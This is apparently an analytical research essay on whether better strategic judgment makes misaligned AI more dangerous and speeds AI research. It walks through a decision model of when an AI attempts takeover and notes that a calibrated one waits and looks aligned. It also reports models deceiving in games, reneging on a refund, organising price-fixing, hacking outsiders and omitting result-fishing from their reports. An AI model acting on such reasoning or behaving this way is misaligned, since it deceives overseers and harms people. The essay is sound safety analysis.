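If developers improve a model's strategic judgment without improving much else, the model may still have goals that nobody intended, and it will then be better at pursuing them. Wei Dai accepts this, which is why his plan for a pause requires the systems to be aligned already. But developers can't yet tell with much confidence which systems are aligned, so it matters how much harm better strategy would do in a misaligned one.

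Whether better strategy would make a misaligned AI more dangerous depends on why the AI has behaved well so far. If it has behaved well only because misbehaving would have failed, better strategy removes its reason to behave well. If it has no use for power, or is content with its work, better strategy may change very little.

### What an AI needs before it seeks power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts out these reasons in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He lists what has to be true of an AI that seeks power because power would help it with some other goal.

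Some of the conditions concern agency. The AI must be able to make plans, and its plans must drive what it does. A language model may write a convincing plot for a fictional general without having any plan of its own. The AI must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. Finally, it must consider what Carlsmith calls rogue options, meaning ways of gaining power that its developers did not intend, which requires understanding the world well enough to recognize these options and what they would bring.

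Other conditions concern motivation. The AI must care about results in the world, over a long enough period for power to be worth having. Extra computing power might help an AI with a coding task, but if the task is due in ten minutes, there may be no time to acquire it.

Finally, seeking power has to be the better choice by the AI's own standards. Carlsmith's example is an employee who thinks she has a roughly 50% chance of stealing about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present job and salary, how much she wants $10 million if she has to spend it on the run under a false name, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

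Writers on AI risk often appeal to "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. Carlsmith thinks this leaves out too much, because power being useful to an AI doesn't mean the AI would try to seize it. Nearly every employee would find more money useful, for example, but most don't rob their company.

Better strategy makes a misaligned AI more likely to notice an option to go rogue, keep to its plan and succeed. The AI may also find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so its scruples restrain it less. But better strategy does not, by itself, make the AI less satisfied with its job or give it new goals.

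Training a model in strategy might give it longer-range motives. Carlsmith expects companies to want AI that can help a business grow over five years, though he doubts they need AI that cares about the unlimited future. A developer could teach strategy by rewarding a model for its results after five simulated years. The model might only learn to predict what happens in year five, or it might also come to care about year five, which would give it a longer-range motive than a coding assistant needs. Developers would find it hard to tell these outcomes apart by the quality of the model's advice.

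Carlsmith also thinks people could get a lot of useful thinking from AI that fails some of the conditions, for example because it has only short-term goals or does not aim at results in the world. One such system would be an adviser that forecasts a treaty's effects without trying to bring any of them about. Strategic advisers are therefore considerably safer to develop than strategic agents, provided that the training really produces a system that only advises.

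For systems that do meet the conditions, he distinguishes "motivation control" (shaping what an AI wants) from "option control" (shaping what it can do). Societies use both to prevent crime, by teaching children that it's wrong and by making it hard to get away with. An AI that is better at strategy is harder to restrain by limiting its options, so safety depends more on its motives.

The classic argument for expecting AI takeover imagines a system so far ahead of everyone that it could easily take over in many different ways. Such a system need not fear failure and can probably find a way that doesn't violate its scruples, so even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough to motivate it. Carlsmith considers the incentives much less clear when takeover is difficult. Near-human AI would face that difficulty, so a moderate improvement in strategy could change whether it attempts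 takeover.

### Whether strategy is the last missing ability

A 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong argues that people should watch for "strategically superhuman" AI agents rather than for vaguer milestones such as AGI. Such agents would be better at real-world strategic action than the best groups of human chief executives, military officers and statesmen. The post claims that AI agents will not pose existential risks until they reach human level at strategy, but probably will soon afterwards. From then on, people would need either to give the agents compatible goals or to reliably limit their abilities.

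Ozzie Gooen replied that an agent on his laptop with little money would not doom anyone, however clever it was. The post's definition of strategic power already allows for this, because it covers what an agent can achieve and not only how well it reasons. An AI sealed inside a perfect simulation, for example, has no strategic power. Gooen agreed that an AI with better-than-human strategy and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage. Another commenter pointed out that people with good AI advisers would become harder to beat, which raises the standard a superhuman agent would have to meet. The post's author accepted that people might stay ahead this way but had little hope of it, because AI agents could use most of the same aids.

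The claim that danger comes "no sooner" than human-level strategy seems too strong. A reckless or overconfident AI that is poor at strategy could still do enormous harm if it were very good at something like biology. People could also lose control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, without any AI planning it. The claim is much more plausible for deliberate takeover, because an AI would have to outmanoeuvre people who are trying to stop it.

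If a misaligned AI lacks only strategy, people who train AI to be strategic may be giving it the last ability it needs to be dangerous. A commenter on Gooen's *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* raised this worry and suggested building AI intellectuals that are more passive but have enough authority to replace academia as the main judge of what is true.

Gooen called the view behind the worry "Strategic Determinism". As he describes it, strategic thinking is the main thing holding AI back, somebody will solve it at an uncertain date, and the future will be largely settled soon afterwards. He finds this too simple, and expects AI to get better at different parts of strategy over a long period, with limited benefits from each. A firm whose strategist was 10% better might become perhaps 5% more effective each year. He also expects AI that is brilliant at programming or finance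 to learn much of the planning it needs from training in those fields, whether or not anyone builds a general strategist.

He would still keep the advisers tightly constrained. They could be slow and cost $10 an hour to consult, and they would not need much power to act. He hopes people will learn to divide strategy into separate skills, some with a better balance of benefit and risk than others.

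Gooen's reply is persuasive about ordinary firms, where strategy is one of many things that matter. It is less reassuring about takeover, where the returns to better strategy may come all at once. If an AI's chance of success rises from 30% to 45%, the AI may behave the same for months and then, at some point during that rise, decide to act.

### Calibration and ability

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. An AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and going on with its job at 0.4. If it thinks its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth

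p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so it makes the attempt when it thinks its chance is above 0.4. Here are three AIs with these same values:

| | True chance | Its own estimate | What it does | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and overconfident | 0.1 | 0.5 | Acts, and usually fails in public | 10% |
| Weak and well calibrated | 0.1 | 0.1 | Waits | 0% for now |
| Strong and well calibrated | 0.5 | 0.5 | Acts, and succeeds half the time | 50% |

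The two weak AIs differ only in calibration, and the calibrated one is less dangerous today. Increasing that AI's ability without changing its calibration would make it far more dangerous. "Better strategic judgment" could mean better calibration or greater ability, and training may well produce both, but it need not. As the previous section described, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models gave worse ranges when they forecast growth that suddenly stopped.

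Calibration also makes an AI easier to deter. Suppose its developers make failure worse for the AI, so that it values failure at −1 instead of 0. An attempt is then worth 2p − 1, and the AI will act only if it thinks its chance of success is above 0.7. The strong, calibrated AI now waits as well, but an overconfident AI that puts its chance at 0.9 still goes ahead, whatever its real chance is. Making the AI more satisfied with its job has a similar effect. If it values compliance at 0.6 and failure at 0, it needs a chance above 0.6.

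A misaligned AI that waits looks just like an aligned one. Imagine five successive models with the same values, whose true chances of taking over if they try are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If they are all overconfident enough to act, the first has a 90% chance of failing and revealing its values while it is still weak. If people then fix the problem for good, the overall chance of a takeover is 10%. If the models are calibrated, the first four wait and the fifth acts, which raises the chance of a takeover to 50% and gives people no earlier failure to learn from.

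This makes calibration look bad, but the result depends on people learning from failures. If they learn nothing, all five overconfident models get their turn. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 15%, so the chance of a takeover is 85%. That is much worse than the calibrated models' 50%. The two cases come out equal if each failed attempt has about a 24% chance of leading to a lasting fix:

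| Chance that a failure leads to a lasting fix | Takeover risk, overconfident models | Takeover risk, calibrated models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 50% |
| 24% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

The figures don't account for what people do while the calibrated models wait. If four generations of AI pass without a takeover attempt, people might use that time to improve alignment, and the fifth model may then not want to take over. They might just as easily take the lack of attempts as proof that there is no problem.

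An open takeover attempt would be hard to ignore, but people can explain away smaller incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety. One concerns incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration may have been the main cause. But almost any early warning will have a similarly innocent explanation, and the company judging it will usually have a commercial interest in accepting that explanation.

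Better calibration in a misaligned AI probably reduces the number of both attempts and warnings, and it is unclear which effect matters more. More ability is bad in every version of the example.

### Whether a wiser AI would hold back

Owen Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI that kills everyone and later regrets it, which suggests that wisdom might help even when alignment has failed. In terms of the example, this AI has overestimated how much it will value success. If it thought harder and realised that a world without people was worth only 0.7 to it, it would need a chance of success above 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 57%, to act. The strong AI in the table would then wait.

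But further thought can also change how much an AI values doing its job. It might conclude that writing marketing copy for the next ten years achieves almost nothing it cares about, and value compliance at 0.2 instead of 0.4. It would then be willing to disobey at much worse odds of success. If intelligence can go with almost any goal, as the orthogonality thesis holds, nothing guarantees that further thought will lead an AI to choices that are better for people.

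Cotton-Barratt's point is strongest for an AI that cares somewhat about people but overlooks this in its hurry to reach another goal, and weak for an AI that has no such concern to rediscover. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and their developers train them to be considerate, so a misaligned successor might well be the first kind.

An AI's uncertainty about what it will want later protects people better against extinction than against loss of control. An AI with this uncertainty has good reason not to destroy anything irreplaceable, including people. But it could also decide to take control first, so that nobody can interrupt it while it works out what it wants. People might survive this, but they would have no say in what happened next.

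Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* recommends machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission and accept correction, because people know things about their own wishes that it doesn't. A reader of the LessWrong post offered this as an alternative to perfect alignment and permanent limits. It is a good reason to build in uncertainty from the start, but it can't fix a system whose goal has nothing to do with human wishes, because that system would learn nothing about its goal by asking people.

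Training a model in strategy would not automatically bring these benefits. Anyone who relies on Cotton-Barratt's argument also has to teach the model to question its goals, and to do so before it is good enough at strategy to act on a bad goal.

### How well AI plans over long periods

Researchers know much more about how large a job AI can finish than about how well it plans against opponents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also done. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. One of the measure's creators explained that it represents how much human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone (METR, 2026).

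*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about ten working weeks in another year. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents could already do one kind of longer task, rebuilding complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks.

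The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the exact horizon lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a five-day horizon could be anywhere from about two days to nearly twelve.

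Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon may also reflect unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

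A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks. METR's November update also included tasks that depend more on judgment, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

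This pattern supports the commenter's fear that strategy might come last. In Carlsmith's terms, AI is getting good at carrying out long plans but remains worse at deciding which plans are worth carrying out. The evidence is indirect, however, because designing a useful test and outwitting an opponent are different skills.

Simulated businesses come closer to strategy. In Vending-Bench, a test that the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, a model runs an imaginary vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers over many months. The early models were erratic, and even the best had runs in which they forgot orders or misread a delivery schedule and never recovered. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could turn $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in a newer version of the test. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its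 balance, and the model promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. In a version with competitors, it organised a price-fixing agreement. METR (2026) included an article about Vending-Bench in the evidence for its review of the model.

Models have also played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then secretly write down their moves. In games that the media company Every ran in 2025, OpenAI's o3 did especially well, often by deceiving its allies. It persuaded Claude Opus 4 to join its coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then betrayed Opus.

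Deception is part of Diplomacy, and Opus 4.6 was following an instruction to make money, so neither result shows that the models had bad goals of their own. But in both cases, the models used deception when it helped them win. A developer who trains a model on games like these and rewards only the final score could teach it to deceive as well as to plan.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, studied strategy between states for the book chapter *AI as Strategist* (2026). He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategic scenarios, had them respond to one another's moves, and then discussed the lessons with them. He expects AI strategists to make dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage. Even models that understood the risk of escalation could be drawn into moves and countermoves that led towards conflict.

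Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, since he ran only a few scenarios on a few models, but it suggests that these models could recognise a danger and still fail to avoid it, which is poor strategy. His main fear is that leaders will hand decisions to AI and then be afraid to take them back because events are moving too fast. If one of those AIs were misaligned, its government would already have given it power, so it would not need to seize that power.

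### When the risk is low because the ability is limited

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It supports this with eight claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without people noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment.

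In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

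The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's checks.

METR had used similar reasoning in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which relied partly on the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability, but it worried that the model might have recognised some alignment tests as tests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

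Weeks of use without incident are good evidence that a model is not both misaligned and rash. They are much weaker evidence against misalignment in a model that can judge its chances and wait, like the calibrated AI in the example. Better strategy would therefore make a clean record less reliable as evidence of safety, as well as making the model more capable.

If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, making it a better strategist removes part of what keeps it safe. Developers first need another reason to consider it safe, such as strong evidence about its goals or safeguards that would hold even if its goals were bad. According to METR, Anthropic did not yet have enough of either for its July models. This seems to be the best current argument against deliberately training the most powerful general-purpose agents in strategy.

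Supporters can answer that those agents will become strategic anyway as they improve. That may be true, but making them strategic early would still lose months in which the models' limits protect people while researchers work on better tests of alignment. The concern applies much less to the small forecasting models described in the previous section, or to structured debates between existing models, because neither gives a powerful agent a new ability. An AI adviser to a ministry that can read documents and write memos, but can't send messages or run programs, would fall in between. It could do little on its own if it went rogue, but it could act through officials if they always followed its advice.

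## Would better judgment speed up AI research?

An AI with no goal of taking over could still make people less safe by helping its developers build a more powerful system before anyone is ready for it. Its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing what to work on, might contribute to this. If training an AI to give good strategic advice also improves its research taste, people who want wiser AI to advise them on the arrival of more powerful systems may make those systems arrive sooner.

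### Why taste matters once code is cheap

AI researchers used to spend days or weeks writing the code to test a promising idea. AI now writes most of that code. In May, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the vast majority of people its author meets at leading laboratories code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly use them to check the code too.

But the laboratory still has to run the experiment, which can keep expensive chips busy for days. If AI can write 1,000 experiments a month and the laboratory has chips for only 100, progress depends on which 100 it runs. Suppose that one experiment in ten teaches the laboratory something useful:

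| Change | Experiments run | Useful share | Useful results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Coding twice as fast | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Twice the computing power | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Twice the useful share | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Twice the computing power and twice the useful share | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Faster coding adds nothing, because the chips were already busy. Doubling the share of experiments that are useful helps as much as doubling the computing power, without requiring a second data centre. The two gains multiply, so a laboratory with more chips benefits more from good judgment about which experiments to run.

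The comparison between taste and chips has limits, because the useful share of experiments can't exceed 100%. A laboratory that starts at 10% can double its share only about three times, though better taste could also make each useful experiment more valuable. Taste also has an advantage over chips, because a researcher who picks the right experiment first can start the next one as soon as it finishes. A laboratory that uses twice as many chips to run two experiments at once must wait for both to finish before building on the results.

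### When taste could feed on itself

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has a mathematical model of what happens after AI takes over all the coding. In the model, the speed of progress depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable, because better taste leads to better AI, which in turn has better taste.

Whether this loop speeds up or dies down depends on two numbers. Suppose that computing power is fixed and that AI software has just become twice as efficient. The easiest ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes 2^β times as much research as the last one. But the improved AI also has better taste, so the same chips do 2^m times as much research. So β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and m measures how fast taste improves. In this simplified version,

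time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(β − m)

If m is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity", because better taste is enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips.

For example, suppose β is 1, so that every doubling takes twice as much research as the last, and the first doubling takes six months. If m is 1.2, the next two take about 5.2 and 4.5 months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would happen in less than four years, which is why people use the word "singularity". In practice, something would stop it. If m is 0.8, the next two doublings take about 6.9 and 7.9 months, and progress slows down.

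Nobody knows either number well, so the model uses a range of values for each. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports the August 2026 estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors. By his estimates, research taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, and a taste-only singularity happens in 51% of simulations. In the middle of his range, m and β are almost equal, so fairly small changes in the evidence about taste could make such a singularity look likely or unlikely.

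### Picking the idea that will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested one part of research taste directly. They gave language models pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. They then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs, each with at least one newer idea.

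A lab that could test only one idea from each pair would therefore pick the better one 77 times in 100 instead of 50, which is about 54% more often for the same computing power.

For comparison, 25 specialists in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, five specialists to each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time and the trained model 64.4%, a difference of only seven pairs. Counting only the best specialist on each topic raised the human score to 60%, two pairs behind the model. The model also scored 63.6% on a set of unpublished ideas, so it had not simply memorised results.

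It seems clear that experts find it hard to pick the better of two written ideas and that a model can learn to do it at least as well as they do. It is less clear how much this would help a good researcher, who also decides which ideas to write down.

### Choosing one experiment after another

In *TasteVal*, the model being tested runs a small research project. The model, called the Researcher, proposes an experiment in words. A second AI, the Coder, writes and runs the code and reports the result, and the Researcher decides what to try next. The Coder is the same in every run, so a model can't score well just by being a good programmer. Each run gets 40 hours on one powerful chip.

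The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn publish an example they did not use. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (words and word fragments) from a pool ten times larger to train a small model that predicts text well in nine languages. The pool contains over a billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, and much of it is spam and cookie notices.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and paid them to read up on the field beforehand. They compared each model with the best human attempt. If that attempt took 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reached in 10, the model got a "compute multiplier" of 2.

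The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So models have become more efficient at reaching a good result much faster than they have improved the best result they can reach.

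Jaffe and Sherburn then put their figure into the AI Futures Project's model. In their tests, taste doubled every 4.6 points on the capability index instead of every 8. This change raised the model's estimated chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that every part of taste improves as fast as the part they measured, and that results from one chip apply to a huge laboratory.

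They also added taste to a second forecast, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress in algorithms sustains itself only if each extra point on the capability index raises research effort by at least about a sixth. Cunningham's team estimated less than a tenth, but left out taste. Adding it matters most when AI has already replaced human researchers. If AI directs every experiment and no research money pays people, progress becomes self-sustaining under most of their assumptions. If a third of the money still pays human researchers, the result holds only under the more favourable assumptions, and it fails completely once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

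The measured rate may well not carry over to real research, because the tasks come with a quick, reliable score, which important research problems often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of both models they tested fell by half or slightly more, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment.

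The models' ideas were not very original either. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to compare 540 of the models' chosen solutions with the published literature, and none contained a new component. None of the human experts' solutions did either, which weakens this as a criticism of the models. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to invent something.

### Saving computing power

If taste is a separate skill, developers should be able to add it to a research system as a component. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *AI Research Preference Models*. Their system writes 15 candidate experiments at a time. A language model then compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the system runs only the winner in full. In a version that uses more compute, an AI first runs small pilot experiments.

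They tested both versions on 20 machine learning tasks, with 24 hours on one chip for each attempt. Scores ran from 0, the worst result by any system, to 1, the best published result. The system scored 0.684 when it chose at random, 0.711 with the tournament and 0.729 with the pilots. Both versions took about 15 hours to reach the score that random choice reached in 24, which saved more than a third of the computing time.

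The same fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, proposed the candidates and chose between them, so the gain did not come from using a more capable judge. But there was little to gain from choosing better. Foster and colleagues calculated that the system would have scored 0.748 if it could have run every candidate without using any time or compute and kept the one that scored best on its own checks. The pilots therefore captured about 70% of the available improvement. Even near-perfect choices would have left the system well short of the best published results, so it needed better candidates to go further.

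### Choosing what to work on

Models do much worse when the task is to decide what research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an AI write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten experienced safety researchers scored them. The researchers often disagreed, so pairs of them discussed and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had clearly preferred one proposal.

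Other researchers agreed with those preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range expected from chance. Some of the models' errors looked fixable. Fable 5 gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, and it scored 69% on proposals written for different questions. With only 92 comparisons, each model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low.

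In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature in four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that people published in 2026. On a scale where 100% is how closely the human papers match one another, the agents reached about 26% for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. The agents often found the problems that people went on to study, but seldom the methods people used. Larger groups of agents and more information about the field did not help much.

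Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI agents that propose unusual ideas have found opportunities that human researchers missed. Experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, and they rated the proposals whose ideas matched no human paper lowest, so the agents had mostly not found neglected opportunities. The models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and stronger models might do better.

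*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a smaller test in which models read a description of a finished project and chose between two next steps, one suggested by the project's authors and one taken from a similar paper. A model counted as agreeing with the project's authors only if it chose their suggestion whichever option came first. Eight models did so between 45% and 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But always picking the option that most resembled the project's description would have scored 80%.

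All three tests use human choices as the standard, which is a problem if experts have poor taste. Wen's specialists agreed with their own group's majority 75% of the time. Five people choosing at random would do so about 69% of the time, so the specialists agreed only slightly more than chance, and their majority was right less than half the time. A model that disagrees with researchers about what to study may sometimes be right. Tests based on real outcomes, such as Wen's and *TasteVal*, are better evidence about taste, but they mostly cover the easier part of it.

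### Whole projects and whole laboratories

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested the whole research process at once. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes.

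GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one came out well by luck. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned it only in passing in its report, and Sol omitted it from its report. Newer models that had probably been trained on descriptions of the human method did better but did not match it.

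This was one attempt to rediscover one method, so it can't show that AI never invents anything useful. Its main lesson may be that a laboratory gains less from its AI's speed if it can't trust the AI's reports and has to check every result. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also found no fundamentally new method when it gave recent models an open-ended optimisation task. However, the models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results.

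Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that research can speed up considerably without such inventions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company, found progress at about twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had not expected this so soon, and they now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

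Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding of no visible bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this finding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

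Google DeepMind has given a more mixed account. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, notes that the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached". But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

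Both of the company's statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, as β implies, AI may be doing a lot of the work just to keep progress at its old speed. The two companies may also differ in how they use AI, or in what they count as progress.

None of this evidence separates the effect of better taste from the effect of easier coding. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That figure may overstate how much Anthropic trusts the AI's taste, because the few percent left to people may include nearly all the decisions that matter, such as whether to abandon a whole approach.

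### Whether taste comes with strategy

The case against training AI in strategy depends on whether an AI that learns broad strategic judgment also acquires research taste. If learning to advise a foreign ministry also teaches an AI to predict which training methods will work, training such advisers brings dangerous AI closer. But if research taste comes mainly from data about experiments, laboratories will get it whether or not anyone trains strategic advisers.

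Ozzie Gooen expects narrow training in each field to capture most of the gains, which fits the second view. AI research provides very good material for such training. A laboratory runs thousands of experiments and keeps the results, and its researchers often know within hours which choice was right, whereas a foreign ministry seldom gets feedback like that.

Wen's experiment supports his view. Although GPT-4.1 was already a capable general model, it could not pick the better idea until it was trained on 6,000 past results. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering did not work and left its accuracy at 48%. From the past results, it learned something closer to the wordless intuition that Oscar Delaney distrusts. In AI research, though, people can check an intuition by running the experiment, which they can't do with advice on a treaty.

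*TASTE* also fits Gooen's view. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance at choosing between safety proposals, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. In *IdeaTaste*, models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than newer models did. Neither result would be likely if taste came automatically with general ability.

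Other results, however, suggest that taste depends on general ability. In *TasteVal*, models' taste rose closely with their general ability, and Jaffe and Sherburn think it may have improved as a by-product, since laboratories may not yet be training for it directly. Wen's training also worked much better on a stronger model. Training on the same 6,000 pairs raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%. A model apparently needs strong general ability before it can learn much from the results of experiments.

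But general ability is not the same as strategic judgment. A model can become more capable by learning more mathematics, programming and facts about AI, all of which would help it choose experiments. Showing that strategy training is dangerous in this way would require training a model on diplomacy or policy alone and finding that it had become better at choosing machine learning experiments, which none of these studies did.

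The closest evidence is about transfer from one science to another. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes models trained to predict which of two papers would get more citations, using papers from computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields. On 160 pairs of papers from biology, which was not in the training data, a small model improved from about 53% to 56% and a larger one from 65% to 71%, or five and nine more correct answers. Citations are also an imperfect measure of good research because they partly reflect how famous a laboratory is, as Trehan and Chopra point out. Some taste does seem to carry over between sciences, but computer science and biology are much more like each other than either is like statecraft.

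Training an AI adviser on treaties and elections probably does little to improve its choice of experiments, and much less than a laboratory could achieve with its own records. Holding back such advisers would therefore do little to slow AI research, and would mainly leave people with worse advice while the research continued.

Choosing what to study resembles strategy more than choosing the next experiment does, because the results come late and nobody can easily score the alternatives. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that current training methods struggle with for this reason. A method for learning from very few examples, of the kind Wei Dai asked about, would probably improve both strategy and the choice of what to study. The danger comes much more from a general method like this than from any particular adviser, and anyone who discovers one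 should think hard before publishing it.

Developers could also test whether training a new strategic adviser had improved its taste in experiments. If the adviser scored no better on something like *TasteVal* than the model it was based on, that would be good evidence that it had not. MacAskill's proposed restriction on AI that can automate AI research would need tests of this kind.

### Faster alignment research too

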